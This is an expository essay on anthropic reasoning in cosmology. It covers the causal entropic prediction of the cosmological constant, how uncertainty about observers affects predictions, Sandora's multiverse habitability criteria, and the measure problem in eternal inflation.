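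The preferred value of Λ depends on when the stars produce this entropy. Their entropy production peaks 2 to 3.5 billion years after the Big Bang. If Λ is large, expansion has removed most matter from the diamond by then. If Λ is small, the diamond is larger, but it captures little extra entropy because most of the additional space comes after the peak. Such universes are also rare under the flat prior. The most probable Λ is one for which the diamond contains the most matter around the time of the peak.

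Bousso and colleagues used two estimates of how star formation has changed over time and obtained medians of 4.5 and 1.7 times our value of Λ. The middle 68% of the distribution runs from 0.3 to 46 times our value in one case and from 0.2 to 11 times in the other, so our value is unremarkable in both. Cline and colleagues reached a similar result with a model in which Λ also affects the rate of star formation.

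The principle still depends on assumptions about life. It assigns twice as many observations to a universe with twice as much glowing dust, although nobody knows whether the number of observers grows in proportion to the dust. It also leaves out the entropy of black holes themselves, which would otherwise dominate. A single black hole of 10 million solar masses has about 100,000 times as much entropy as all the stars in our diamond produce. Bousso and colleagues exclude black hole entropy because they see no connection between it and observers, which may be right but is a judgement about what observers need.

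The exclusion may not protect the prediction. Phillips and Albrecht (2009), in *Effects of Inhomogeneity on the Causal Entropic prediction of Lambda*, point out that black holes eventually evaporate and release their entropy as ordinary radiation. A black hole of 10 million solar masses takes about 10^86 years to evaporate. If a typical diamond still contains one by then, the radiation can add more entropy than all the stars produced. The weight then becomes proportional to 1/Λ, as in Starkman and Trotta's calculation, and the preferred value disappears. If typical diamonds are nearly empty by then, the original prediction survives. Phillips and Albrecht find that the outcome depends on how one chooses a typical diamond.

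Most of the agreement with the observed Λ comes from the causal diamond rather than from entropy. Bousso and colleagues say that using more explicit conditions to count observers inside the diamond would not have changed their result significantly. Their success therefore depends mainly on whether the measure should count only one diamond per universe.

### Averaging over what we do not know

The earlier toy case shows how ignorance about life affects a prediction in general. Its observer weight was exp(−x/s), where a small s means that observers quickly become rare as x increases. We measure x = 1.

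| Assumption | Chance of a value no greater than ours | Middle 95% of predicted values |
|---|---|---|
| s = 1 | 63% | 0.03 to 3.7 |
| s = 10 | 9.5% | 0.25 to 37 |
| s = 500 | 0.2% | 13 to 1,800 |
| All three equally probable | 24% | 0.07 to 1,300 |

The same measurement is typical if s = 1 and very surprising if s = 500. If we don't know s, we should average the predictions, weighting each by how plausible its value of s is, as in the last row.

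The averaged prediction is vague. Its middle 95% covers a factor of about 18,000, compared with about 150 for any single s. Suppose we had measured x = 100. If s = 10, the chance of a value at least that large is about 1 in 20,000, so the measurement would have been strong evidence against the hypothesis. The averaged version gives such a value a 27% chance, so the same measurement would have been little evidence against it.

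Averaging also weakens the support a successful prediction can give a hypothesis, because it spreads the probability over more values. At x = 1, the averaged hypothesis has a likelihood of 0.15, compared with 0.37 if we had known that s = 1. With three equally plausible options, averaging can't reduce the likelihood to less than a third of the best option's, but with a hundred options of which only one fits, it can reduce it to nearly a hundredth.

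We also need a prior for s to describe our uncertainty about biology, and the multiverse theory does not supply one. Similarly, Trotta and Starkman give separate results for different arrival times of observers because averaging over them would require another prior that nobody knows how to choose.

### Choosing the weight after the measurement

Choosing the s that fits best avoids the vague average, but the resulting fit is no evidence for the multiverse, because we could get it whatever we measured and whether or not other universes exist. In the toy case, setting s to 1.44 times the measured value puts the measurement at the median, with the highest possible typicality score of one half, whether we measure 1 or 1,000,000.

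A real calculation can involve the same temptation. Using stellar mass as the proxy, *Testing anthropic reasoning for the cosmological constant* (2016) found a 6.7% chance of a Λ no greater than ours. Totani, Omiya and colleagues then added a condition for life in *Lethal radiation from nearby supernovae helps to explain the small cosmological constant* (2018). In universes with a larger Λ, the galaxies that form are denser, so planets are more often close to an exploding star. At 50 times our Λ, every clump of dark matter is more than ten times as dense as one that formed in our universe 10 billion years after the Big Bang.

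The result depends on how many lethal explosions we should expect near a planet like ours in the time observers take to evolve:

| Expected lethal explosions | Share of planets like ours that escape | Chance of a Λ no greater than ours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 6.7% |
| 1 | 37% | 19% |
| 3 | 5% | 41% |

The condition has independent support. An explosion within about 33 light-years could badly damage the ozone layer, and Earth should experience roughly one every 500 million years. But the lethal distance is uncertain, and choosing 3 because it gives the best match would be fitting the weight to the data. Totani and colleagues already knew that stellar mass alone gave a low probability when they introduced the condition. Other hazards could be added, and some might make our value less typical.

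Astronomers could determine the number of lethal explosions from evidence that does not involve Λ. If Totani and colleagues are right, we live near the highest density of stars at which observers can survive. Astronomers should then find fewer signs of life on otherwise suitable planets in more crowded parts of the galaxy.

### Predictions that survive a change of weight

Ignorance about life does little harm if every plausible weight gives a similar answer. Barnes, Elahi and colleagues (2018), in *Galaxy Formation Efficiency and the Multiverse Explanation of the Cosmological Constant*, tried three models of when observers appear. In the first, they appear 5 billion years after their star forms. In the second, their rate depends on how many stars are still in the stable, hydrogen-burning part of their lives. The third also favours stars rich in heavy elements. Sorini and colleagues list the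 resulting probabilities of a Λ no greater than ours:

| Rule for counting | Fixed delay | Stable stars | Stable stars rich in heavy elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| By mass | 1.9% | 1.9% | 2.5% |
| By causal patch | 86% | 90% | 93% |
| By causal diamond | 73% | 86% | 90% |

Within each row, the choice of observer model hardly affects the prediction. We can therefore make a fairly definite prediction without knowing these details of life, provided we know which row to use.

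The choice of observer model affects a prediction more under some counting rules than others. *Anthropic Likelihood for the Cosmological Constant and the Primordial Density Perturbation Amplitude* (Hong, Stewart and Zoe, 2011) compares three versions of the galaxy proxy. Under the usual way of counting, the typicality score of our Λ ranges from 0.025 to 0.11. Under two other rules, the highest score is only about 1.5 times the lowest, because those rules already give little weight to universes with a large Λ, where the three versions disagree.

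A weight that works tolerably for one constant may work very badly for another. Hong and colleagues counted objects at least as massive as the Milky Way, then switched to objects of exactly its mass, in both cases 6 billion years after the Big Bang. Under the usual counting rule, the switch lowers the score for Λ from 0.043 to 0.025. For the size of the early density variations, with a flat prior, it raises the score from about 5 in 100 million to 0.17. Some of this improvement probably comes from how the mass was chosen. Hong and colleagues used the Milky Way's mass because we live there, and density variations like ours make galaxies of that mass common.

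### Whether one example of life is enough

All these proxies draw on what we know about life on one planet. Observers elsewhere might not need planets, heavy elements or even stars, in which case we may be counting the wrong things.

The usual reply is that a proxy only has to give the right relative numbers of observers, since a constant number of observers per star cancels out of the weighting formula. This holds even if most observers are unlike us, as long as their number is proportional to the number of stars. Piran and Jimenez (2015), in *Cosmic explosions, life in the Universe and the Cosmological Constant*, use this reasoning to set aside extinctions caused by short gamma-ray bursts, which are brief and very energetic explosions. They expect these extinctions to reduce the number of observers equally for every Λ.

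The reply fails when the unknown factor changes with the constant. In the toy case with s = 10, if the number of observers per star also falls as exp(−x/10), the combined weight is exp(−x/5), and the chance of a value no greater than ours rises from 9.5% to 18%. Deaths from nearby supernovae are one such factor. The number of planets per star may be another. Sorini and colleagues note that it cancels only if stars form with the same mix of masses everywhere, which they doubt because the density and temperature of star-forming gas probably change over time.

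The reply would also fail if many observers got their energy from something other than starlight, since their numbers might depend on Λ quite differently.

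## Using the multiverse to predict what life requires

Most multiverse calculations predict the constants from an assumption about what observers need. The physicist McCullen Sandora instead starts with the measured constants and asks which assumptions about observers would make them typical. If a proposed requirement for life, called a habitability criterion, would make a typical observer very unlikely to measure our constants, then the multiverse hypothesis predicts that the criterion is false. Astronomers may eventually be able to check this prediction by studying other planets.

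Sandora has pursued this idea, sometimes with colleagues, in ten papers published between 2019 and 2025 under the title *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability*. In the first, Sandora calculates that our universe's physical constants would be atypical if the chance of intelligent life developing around a star were proportional to the star's lifetime. The multiverse hypothesis therefore predicts that lifetime has no such effect. If astronomers later found that life was more common around long-lived stars, that would be evidence against the multiverse.

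### Estimating the number of observers

To compare universes, Sandora adapts the Drake equation, which astronomers use to organise guesses about how many civilisations our galaxy contains. The number of observers in a universe is

N★ × f_p × n_e × f_bio × f_int × N_obs.

Here N★ is the number of stars, f_p is the share of stars with planets, and n_e is the number of habitable planets around each of those stars. The next two factors are the share of habitable planets that develop life and the share of planets with life that develop intelligence. N_obs is the number of observers that each intelligent species produces. The product is the observer weight. Only how it changes with the constants matters, and each habitability criterion is a guess about how it changes.

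The 2019 papers vary three constants: the strength of electromagnetism, the ratio of the electron's mass to the proton's, and the strength of gravity. The first two could only roughly double before hydrogen became unstable or the usual fusion reactions in stars stopped. Gravity could be 134 times stronger before every star burned out too soon for intelligent life, which Sandora assumes needs about a billion years. Our gravity is therefore far below that maximum, and most of the criteria that fail do so because they favour stronger gravity.

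The simplest criterion treats all stars as equally habitable. Let γ be the strength of gravity, defined as the proton's mass divided by the Planck mass, a much larger mass that physicists calculate from the constants of gravity, light and quantum theory. When γ is larger, a star needs less matter to ignite, so the same gas makes more stars, in proportion to γ³. Sandora's prior gives every factor of ten in γ the same number of universes, which makes the prior density proportional to 1/γ. The product is proportional to γ², so the probability of gravity no stronger than ours is

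(1/134)³ ≈ 0.0000004,

or about 4 in 10 million. If stars must also emit light suitable for photosynthesis, Sandora finds a probability of about 8 in 10 million. The multiverse hypothesis therefore predicts that some stars are more habitable than others, although Sandora concedes that few people would bet against this.

The third paper works out the lifetime example. A star's lifetime, measured against the speed of chemical reactions, is proportional to 1/γ². This cancels the γ² above, so every strength of gravity up to the limit is equally probable. The probability of gravity no stronger than ours is then 1/134, or about 0.7%. Under this criterion, typical observers live in universes with stronger gravity than ours, where stars burn out sooner but are far more numerous.

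The most successful criterion in the early papers makes the number of observers proportional to the entropy that a planet produces as it turns starlight into heat over its star's lifetime, provided the light suits photosynthesis. In universes with weaker gravity, planets produce more entropy, which offsets the smaller number of stars. With this criterion, the typicality scores are 0.38 for both gravity and the mass ratio, and 0.24 for electromagnetism.

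The success of the entropy criterion makes the lifetime prediction harder to test. A long-lived star delivers more entropy, so life should be more common around such stars even if lifetime itself has no effect. Astronomers would have to separate the two explanations, and Sandora leaves open how many inhabited planets they would need to find.

Including planets changes much less. The second paper finds that planets form across nearly the whole range of constants, so their existence does little to explain why we are in this universe.

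### Why we orbit a star like the Sun

A criterion also has to fit our position within our own universe. Small stars are common and last a long time, so the entropy criterion on its own would put nearly all observers around them. Sandora calculates how many observers would orbit a star at least as massive as the Sun if some further condition ruled out most small stars:

| Condition added to the entropy criterion | Share of observers with a star at least as massive as the Sun |
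|---|---|
| None | 0.013% |
| Photosynthesis works with a wide range of starlight | 2.4% |
| Photosynthesis works only with light like the Sun's | 42% |
| Tidally locked planets have no observers | 53% |

A tidally locked planet always keeps the same side facing its star, as the Moon does with Earth. Tidal locking is common around small stars, because a planet must orbit close to them to stay warm. Sandora therefore predicts that tidally locked planets are unsuitable for complex life, that photosynthesis needs light like the Sun's, or both.

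This part of the argument does not depend on there being other universes. Even if ours is the only one, the fact that we orbit the Sun is some evidence that small stars are poor places for observers.

The ninth paper, from May 2025, applies similar reasoning to other unusual environments. If such an environment is R times as common as places like ours, and at least 5% of observers live somewhere like ours, then that environment can be at most 19/R times as habitable. This sets only a weak limit for red stars, which outnumber yellow ones by 7 to 3 and so can be at most 19 × 3/7, or 8.1, times as habitable.

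Some limits are much stricter in a multiverse, where R may be far larger. For example, Sandora finds that, based on our universe alone, rogue planets, which drift through space without a star, can be at most 0.31 times as habitable as planets with stars. Averaging over the multiverse lowers this limit to about 0.0005. Life on a rogue planet could not rely on photosynthesis, so it would also be possible in the many universes whose starlight is unsuitable. If rogue planets were even slightly habitable, they would contain most of the multiverse's observers. In the same paper, Sandora concludes that life cannot depend on ice floating on water, although biologists have long suggested that it does.

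### Testing 34,074 combinations of criteria

The tenth paper, from September 2025, varies six constants. It adds the masses of the up and down quarks, which make up protons and neutrons, and the typical density of galaxies. It includes three further observations: the mass of our star, the energy of the carbon state that Hoyle predicted, and the amount of carbon and oxygen relative to magnesium and silicon. Each combination of criteria therefore has nine scores, and Sandora judges it by the lowest.

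Sandora tested 34,074 combinations of up to eight criteria. Some criteria concern stars and planets, for example a minimum stellar lifetime or a large moon that keeps the planet's tilt steady. Others concern the source of the first organic molecules, which might have been lightning, hot springs on the sea floor or asteroid impacts.

The median lowest score was 7 in a million. Only 14% of the combinations had a lowest score above 0.01, and 1.4% had one above 0.1. Sandora concludes that compatibility with the multiverse is "the extreme exception, rather than the rule".

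These percentages partly reflect how Sandora drew up the list. A list with more variations on a successful criterion would have produced more successes. The combinations are also not equally plausible, so 1.4% is not the probability that the multiverse is compatible with the true requirements for life.

The criteria were chosen to fit the constants, so matching the constants is not evidence for the multiverse unless astronomers or biologists later establish the criteria independently. The same is true of any observer weight chosen this way.

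### How low a score has to be

A threshold of 0.1 is too strict. If the multiverse exists and a combination of criteria is true, each score exceeds 0.1 with probability 0.8, because typicality scores are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. If the nine scores are independent, the probability that all of them do is

0.8⁹ ≈ 0.13.

The true combination would therefore fail this test about 87% of the time. With a threshold of 0.01, it would pass with probability 0.98⁹, or about 83% of the time.

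Sandora describes each of the three additional scores as the probability of a value at least as large as ours, which suggests that the scores use only one tail and can range from 0 to 1. If so, the true combination would pass the first threshold 19% of the time and the second 86% of the time.

The scores are not independent, because a criterion such as photosynthesis depends on several constants. If all nine scores rose and fell together, the true combination would pass the higher threshold 80% of the time instead of 13%. The lower threshold is more reliable. Each score has at most a 2% chance of falling below 0.01, so the chance that at least one of the nine does so is at most 18%, however they are related.

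A lowest score between 0.01 and 0.1 is therefore no reason to reject a combination. Even a score slightly below 0.01 is weaker evidence than it would be if there were only one score, because each combination has nine chances to get one that low. If the nine scores were independent, a threshold of about 0.003 would reject the true combination 5% of the time. The median combination's lowest score is 7 in a million, which is far below all of these thresholds.

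### Predictions about physics and the galaxy

The September 2025 paper also makes predictions about fundamental physics. The most extreme prediction is about grand unified theories, in which the electromagnetic, weak and strong forces become a single force at very high energies. In what Sandora calls a flexible theory, the masses of some very heavy particles vary between universes. This makes universes with stronger gravity and electromagnetism much more common. For one combination of criteria that otherwise fits well, this shift reduces the lowest score from 0.21 to about 8 in 10 trillion. A rigid theory, in which these masses do not vary independently, does not have this problem.

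For dark matter, Sandora compares 12 cosmological scenarios, each with 4,500 combinations of criteria. The most successful scenario has 32 combinations whose lowest score is above 0.1. Two scenarios have none. In both, dark matter consists of particles left over when the expansion of the universe stopped them from destroying one another, and a high-energy process created the excess of matter over antimatter.

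This is weak evidence against those two scenarios. Their best combinations have lowest scores of 0.059 and 0.082, but even the true combination would have a lowest score below 0.082 about 80% of the time if its nine scores were independent. Sandora also says that we can't strongly disfavour any scenario until we know more about what life needs.

Several theories of life's origin do badly in nearly every scenario. The worst is the theory that high-energy protons from the young Sun supplied the energy to make organic molecules. Theories based on extreme ultraviolet light or panspermia, the idea that life arrived from another planet, do somewhat better but still poorly.

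The last group of predictions concerns dangers within galaxies. Sandora supposes that some hazard spares a certain share of planetary systems in our universe and recalculates the scores. The table gives the lowest score among the six constants, for one combination of criteria:

| Share of systems spared | Passing stars | Supernovae | Black holes at galaxy centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.24 | 0.024 | 0.21 |
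| 90% | 0.020 | 0.004 | 0.080 |
| 50% | 0.012 | 0.006 | 0.053 |

Sandora concludes that these hazards should rarely prevent life in our universe. At a threshold of 0.01, only the supernova figures for 90% and 50% count as failures. The prediction about passing stars agrees with a study Sandora cites, which estimates that such stars disrupt only about 0.5% of planetary systems over 5 billion years.

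The prediction about supernovae conflicts with another multiverse argument. Totani and colleagues' explanation of the cosmological constant works best if only 5% of planets like ours escape nearby supernovae, whereas Sandora's calculation disfavours a world in which even 10% are lost. Both calculations may be done correctly, since they vary different constants, but their predictions can't both be true. Finding out how dangerous supernovae are would show which one is right.

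### From decisive tests to conditional predictions

In 2019, Sandora wrote that a single failed prediction would be strong evidence against the multiverse, and that some predictions could reach a significance of 6σ. The later papers are more cautious. In a 2023 paper on the origin of life, Sandora and four colleagues explained that one criterion can change how well another fits, so they usually have to make predictions about combinations of criteria. By September 2025, Sandora was calling most predictions conditional and the estimates behind them "decidedly back of the envelope". The analysis "can in no sense be considered complete or final", and Sandora considers the method more important than the current results.

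This caution is justified, because small additions to the model have changed its predictions considerably. Until 2025, Sandora assumed that the share of gas that turns into stars did not depend on the constants. The September paper estimates how it does. In this model, giant black holes stop star formation more easily where gravity is weak, so universes with weak gravity lose observers. The table shows what this does to gravity's score when the density of galaxies also varies:

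| Combination of criteria | Constant star formation | Varying star formation |
|---|---|---|
| Photosynthesis with light like the Sun's, entropy, and a suitable carbon-to-oxygen ratio | 0.12 | 0.004 |
| The same, with life starting from molecules made in asteroid impacts | 0.001 | 0.29 |

The first combination had been Sandora's standard example of success. Its score falls to 0.01 if the density of galaxies stays fixed, instead of 0.004. The second combination had failed because the entropy and asteroid criteria both favour weak gravity. The change in star formation now offsets their effect.

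This result overturned a main prediction that Sandora and colleagues made in 2023, that the origin of life and the development of intelligence could not both depend on how much energy or raw material was available. The second combination assumes that both do. They had also found that a single giant impact was an unlikely source of the first organic molecules, but the best combination now includes this source in 7 of the 12 cosmological scenarios.

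Even the original example has changed. In 2019, Sandora expected that finding life to be more common around long-lived stars would count against the multiverse. For the most successful scenario in the September paper, however, the best combination of up to five criteria makes habitability proportional to stellar lifetime, and its lowest score is 0.19. Sandora warns against reading much into the details of the best combinations, because others score nearly as well, but such a finding would no longer count clearly against the multiverse. All these predictions changed because the model changed, without any new observation of life.

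### How much a confirmed or failed prediction would count

Suppose biologists think a certain criterion is as likely to be true as false. Suppose also that, in a multiverse, a typical observer is 100 times more likely to see our constants if the criterion is true than if it is false. Someone who believes in the multiverse should conclude from the constants that the odds are 100 to 1 in favour of the criterion, a probability of 99%. Assume for now that someone who believes in a single universe learns nothing about the criterion from the constants and still gives it a probability of 50%.

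If the criterion turns out to be true, the Bayes factor is 0.99/0.5, or about 2 in favour of the multiverse. If it is false, the likelihoods are 0.0099 and 0.5, and the factor is about 50 against the multiverse. A true criterion supports the multiverse only weakly because it already had a probability of 0.5 under the single-universe hypothesis.

A prediction that biologists did not expect would provide more support:

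| Probability of the criterion before considering the constants | Factor for the multiverse if true | Factor against the multiverse if false |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 11 |
| 50% | 2 | 50 |
| 95% | 1.05 | 95 |

The last row is relevant to Sandora's predictions about small stars. In the earlier table, 42% of observers have a star at least as massive as the Sun if photosynthesis needs light like the Sun's, but only 2.4% do if it works with a wide range of light. The Sun's mass therefore favours the need for Sun-like light by roughly 18 to 1, whether or not other universes exist. Someone who began with even odds would already be about 95% confident that photosynthesis needs such light, so confirming it would provide almost no support for the multiverse.

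The assumption that a believer in a single universe can learn nothing about the criterion from the constants holds if a deeper law fixes them regardless of what life needs. It may fail if the constants were a matter of chance. Suppose observers are so rare that most universes with suitable constants would contain none. The probability that a universe contains any observers is then proportional to the number it would have on average. Given that observers exist, the single universe should follow the same weighting formula as a multiverse. Someone who believes in this kind of single universe should also give the criterion odds of 100 to 1, so testing it would not favour either hypothesis.

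The factor of 50 also assumes that Sandora's calculation is right. Suppose there is a 20% chance that some omitted effect would remove the preference for the criterion. The probability of the criterion being false, if there is a multiverse, is then

0.8 × 0.0099 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.108,

and the factor against the multiverse falls from about 50 to less than 5. Given how much the treatment of star formation changed the results, 20% is not a pessimistic figure.

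The choice of prior could have a similar effect. Sandora and colleagues rated each combination by multiplying eight scores. When they replaced the prior for gravity with a flat one, the rating changed by an average factor of 91, close to the preference of 100 in the example. The effect was smaller for the combinations that fitted best, and Sandora and colleagues consider the original prior better motivated.

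They call this rating a "naive" Bayes factor, but it uses typicality scores, which are not likelihoods. The difference is modest in the simple cases above. For gravity, the lifetime criterion does about 18,000 times better than counting stars when measured by the scores, and about 6,000 times better when measured by likelihoods. Multiplying the scores also treats them as independent, which can count the same disagreement several times.

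### What telescopes could settle

In 2019, Sandora expected the James Webb Space Telescope to examine the atmospheres of several Earth-sized planets, and later telescopes to study enough of them to provide useful statistics. If an atmosphere contains gases that react quickly with one another, something must be replacing them, and that could be life. This method could detect microbes that alter a planet's atmosphere, but Sandora's predictions are about observers.

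The 2022 paper on chemical elements assumes that observers occur roughly where complex life does, and that complex life needs much the same conditions as simple life. Sandora and colleagues acknowledge that microbes can survive in a wider range of conditions than complex life can. On Earth, microbes existed for roughly three billion years before animals did, so conditions that suit microbes may seldom produce observers.

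The multiverse hypothesis predicts that rogue planets, and perhaps tidally locked planets, have few observers. Finding microbes there would not refute this prediction, because the microbes might never evolve into anything more complex. Finding no life there would support the prediction, but a successful prediction usually adds little support for the multiverse.

Microbes would be more informative where the multiverse hypothesis predicts that something is unimportant for life. For example, the 2022 paper predicts that life does not depend strongly on how much nitrogen a planet has. If astronomers found life on many planets but never on those with little nitrogen, observers would presumably need nitrogen too, and the prediction would have failed. This would be weak evidence against the multiverse, however, because Sandora and colleagues say that a need for nitrogen is only mildly incompatible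 with it, and that the conflict is smaller if life also requires a particular ratio of carbon to oxygen.

Astronomers would also need to examine many planets. Suppose that 10% of the Earth-like planets that are not tidally locked show signs of life. If tidally locked planets were equally habitable, the chance of finding no signs of life on any of 30 such planets would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. If the figure were 1% instead of 10%, reaching similar confidence would take about 300 tidally locked planets.

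## How to count universes when there are infinitely many

The weighting formula starts from the ensemble prior, the share of universes with each value of a constant. But eternal inflation never stops producing universes, so every kind that can form does so infinitely often. The share with a given value is then infinity divided by infinity, which is undefined. To define it, physicists have to choose a measure, a rule for assigning relative frequencies when there are infinitely many universes. Guth and Vanchurin (2011), in *Eternal Inflation, Global Time Cutoff Measures, and a Probability Paradox*, point out that without a measure, physicists could use a theory only to distinguish possible events from impossible ones.

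### Reordering the whole numbers

Half of the whole numbers seem to be odd. In the order 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, the first ten include five odd numbers and the first thousand include 500. Now write two odd numbers before each even one:

1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6, ...

Every whole number still appears exactly once, so the collection is the same. But two of the first three numbers are now odd, as are six of the first nine, and the share of odd numbers approaches two thirds. If ten odd numbers came before each even one, the share would approach ten elevenths. Norton (2018), in *Eternal inflation*, quotes the two-thirds example from Alan Guth, who proposed inflation.

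Unlike the whole numbers, universes have no familiar order. Relativity provides no single clock for all of space, so listing universes by when they formed gives different orders depending on the clock used.

### A cutoff at a fixed time

One family of measures includes only what happens before a cutoff time, then lets that time grow without limit. De Simone and colleagues describe the procedure:

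1. Choose a patch of inflating space and imagine particles of dust spread evenly through it, each with a clock.
2. Follow each particle as space expands, and stop when its clock reaches the cutoff.
3. Count the events of type A and type B in the region the particles have swept out.
4. Move the cutoff later and later, and take the value that the ratio of A to B approaches.

The result depends on the type of clock, but usually not on the starting patch. Because the inflating space grows exponentially, most universes at any moment have only just formed. Most of the volume therefore lies close to the cutoff, and the location of the cutoff depends on the clock.

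The obvious choice of time for the cutoff, the proper time shown by an ordinary clock, skews the count toward observers who appear early in their universe's history. Suppose the number of universes grows tenfold every billion years, and in each universe equal numbers of observers appear 13 billion and 14 billion years after it forms. However late the cutoff is, ten times as many universes will have reached 13 billion years as 14 billion, so the early observers will outnumber the late ones by 10 to 1.

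The real imbalance would be far larger, because the fastest-inflating vacuum sets the growth rate. De Simone and colleagues estimate a factor of about exp(10^60) in favor of observers who evolve a billion years faster than we did. Those observers would measure a microwave background of 2.9 degrees above absolute zero, whereas we measure 2.73. Nearly all observers should therefore see a hotter sky than ours, unless evolving that fast is improbable enough to cancel the factor. Physicists call this the youngness paradox. *Boltzmann babies in the proper time measure* (2007) concludes that it rules out the measure "at an extremely high level of confidence".

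Some critics have argued that inflation makes a universe like ours unlikely. *Inflationary paradigm after Planck 2013* (2013) replies that their argument relies on this failed measure.

### The scale-factor cutoff

The scale-factor cutoff uses the same procedure with a different clock, which shows how much the space around each particle has expanded:

t = ln a,

where a is the expansion factor. In one unit of this time, every expanding region grows in volume by the same factor, so a fast-inflating vacuum gains no advantage. Observers who see the sky at 2.73 degrees now have (2.73/2.9)³, or about 0.8, times the weight of those who see it at 2.9 degrees. This is a mild bias towards youth that conflicts with nothing we observe.

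This measure also makes a large Λ improbable. The larger Λ is, the sooner expansion accelerates and the fewer years pass before the cutoff, which leaves less time for galaxies and observers to form. De Simone and colleagues found that values more than about ten times ours are very unlikely. They also included negative values, which make a universe collapse. Our Λ fits very well if observers can arise only before the collapse starts, but it is just within two standard deviations of the mean if they can arise right up to the end.

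However, the clock has to be exactly right. *Measure Problem for Eternal and Non-Eternal Inflation* (2010) considers a family of clocks with an adjustable number β, which is zero for the scale-factor clock. Any positive β brings back the youngness paradox, and any negative β implies that most observers live in cold, nearly empty space.

The clock also fails where observers live, because galaxies do not expand. De Simone and colleagues follow each particle until its clock first reaches the cutoff, but a particle inside a galaxy may never reach it, so a large Λ no longer shortens the time available for observers. *Properties of the scale factor measure* (2008) finds that the predicted Λ roughly matches the observed value if one ignores the collapse of matter into galaxies, but is much larger if one applies De Simone and colleagues' rule to collapsed regions. *Eternal inflation predicts that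 time will end* (2010) calls the attempts to fix the definition "somewhat ad-hoc". *4-volume cutoff measure of the multiverse* (2019) proposes a clock that measures the spacetime volume swept out so far, which keeps increasing even where space contracts.

Every cutoff of this kind also interrupts a fixed share of observers, however late it is set, because so many universes are always young. *Eternal inflation predicts that time will end* takes this literally and concludes that time could end for us too. Guth and Vanchurin reply that the cutoff is only a device for calculating. Similarly, the whole numbers continue after a computer listing them runs out of memory.

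Guth and Vanchurin accept that measures based on a time cutoff have a consequence they call time-delay bias. Suppose many laboratories each toss a fair coin, and the total number of tosses so far doubles every hour. If the laboratories announce heads at once and tails an hour later, then by any cutoff they will have announced heads twice as often as tails. Guth and Vanchurin argue that this is peculiar but consistent. They do not insist that such measures are correct, and write that, as far as they know, nobody has the right answer.

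### The causal patch

Another approach, which comes from a puzzle about black holes, considers only what one observer could access. Someone who falls into a black hole and someone who stays outside can seem to have copies of the same quantum information, although quantum theory forbids copying it. The contradiction disappears if physics has to describe only what a single observer can detect. Bousso applied this idea to the multiverse, and argues in Quanta Magazine's *In a Multiverse, What Are the Odds?* that the accessible region, "being all anyone can ever measure, is also all there is".

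Under the causal patch measure, physicists choose one imaginary path through spacetime and count only the observers who could still send a signal to it. The causal diamond, the region used in the entropy calculation, includes only those observers whom a signal from the start of the path could also have reached. In a universe with a positive Λ, both regions contain a finite amount of matter, and a larger Λ empties them sooner.

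If Λ is exactly zero, the regions are infinite and the problem returns. A more serious weakness is that the result depends on where the path starts, because the starting vacuum may make the path much more likely to enter some universes than others. The measure therefore needs a theory of how everything began. *Measure Problem for Eternal and Non-Eternal Inflation* notes that under one well-known theory, the Hartle–Hawking wave function, most observers in causal diamonds would be Boltzmann brains, short-lived products of random fluctuations.

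### The effect on a real prediction

Barnes and colleagues tested how much the choice of measure changes the predicted Λ. They ran seven simulations of galaxy formation, each with a different Λ. All seven started with the same arrangement of matter and used the same rules for cooling gas, forming stars and feeding black holes. Each simulated a cube that would now be about 80 million light-years across in our universe. Barnes and colleagues assumed that star formation would keep declining exponentially after the simulations ended.

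They then applied three measures to the same simulations. The mass-weighted measure, which makes each unit of mass equally likely to be in a universe with any given Λ, gives a 1.9% to 2.5% chance of a Λ no greater than ours. The causal patch and causal diamond measures give 73% to 93%.

The typicality scores are 0.019 to 0.025 for the mass-weighted measure and 0.07 to 0.27 for the other two. Our Λ is therefore surprisingly low under the mass-weighted measure and somewhat high under the other two.

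Barnes and colleagues also checked how much of the result came from galaxies. They recalculated the median Λ using the star formation rate from the simulation without a cosmological constant, so that Λ could affect only the size of the patch or diamond. The table gives the medians relative to our Λ:

| When observers appear | Patch, full calculation | Patch, same star formation for every Λ | Diamond, full calculation | Diamond, same star formation for every Λ |
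|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a fixed delay | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Around stable stars | 0.089 | 0.095 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Around stable stars rich in heavy elements | 0.07 | 0.072 | 0.17 | 0.18 |

The medians barely change, so the predictions come almost entirely from the geometry of the patch and diamond. Weinberg's mechanism, in which Λ prevents galaxies from forming, contributes little. In our universe, star formation peaked 3.5 billion years after the Big Bang, long before expansion began to accelerate, at 7.6 billion years. Even a Λ ten times larger would have reduced star formation only slightly.

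Under the mass-weighted measure, only the effect of Λ on galaxies limits its value, and the median Λ is 45 to 59 times the value we observe. The median rises to about 200 times our value when Barnes and colleagues extrapolate beyond the largest Λ they simulated.

### When the early density variations also differ

Even with a perfect measure, we would still need to know which constants vary together. The calculations above vary only Λ and hold other constants fixed, including Q, the size of the density variations in the early universe, which is about 1 part in 100,000 in our universe.

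If Q is larger, galaxies form earlier, when matter is denser and a given Λ has less effect. The largest Λ that still allows galaxies is proportional to Q³, so making Q ten times larger raises this limit a thousandfold. With a flat prior, there are also many more universes with these larger values of Λ.

Graesser, Hsu and colleagues, in *Anthropic Distribution for Cosmological Constant and Primordial Density Perturbations*, calculated the effect, and theirs is the calculation behind the figure of one in 10,000 that Smolin cites. They assumed that observers can exist only within a limited range of Q, because a small Q produces too few stars and a large one produces too many giant black holes. With Q fixed, the chance of a Λ no greater than ours had been 5% to 12%. The table shows what happens when Q varies:

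| Prior density of Q | Range of Q that allows observers | Chance of a Λ no greater than ours |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to 1/Q³ | 1/10 to 10 times ours | 5% to 7% |
| Proportional to 1/Q^0.9 | 1/10 to 10 times ours | 0.1% to 0.3% |
| Proportional to 1/Q^0.9 | 1/15 to 15 times ours | 0.04% to 0.1% |
| Proportional to Q | 1/10 to 10 times ours | 0.05% to 0.1% |
| Proportional to Q | 1/15 to 15 times ours | 0.01% to 0.04% |

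The last prior comes from simple models of inflation in which Q is proportional to the square root of a constant λ. If λ has a flat prior, larger values of Q are more common.

In *Anthropic prediction for Λ and the Q catastrophe*, Garriga and Vilenkin propose predicting the ratio of Λ to Q³ instead of Λ itself. The distribution of this ratio does not depend on the prior for Q, and the value we observe is well within its middle 95%. This saves one prediction, but as Graesser and colleagues reply, it does not explain why Λ and Q are both so small.

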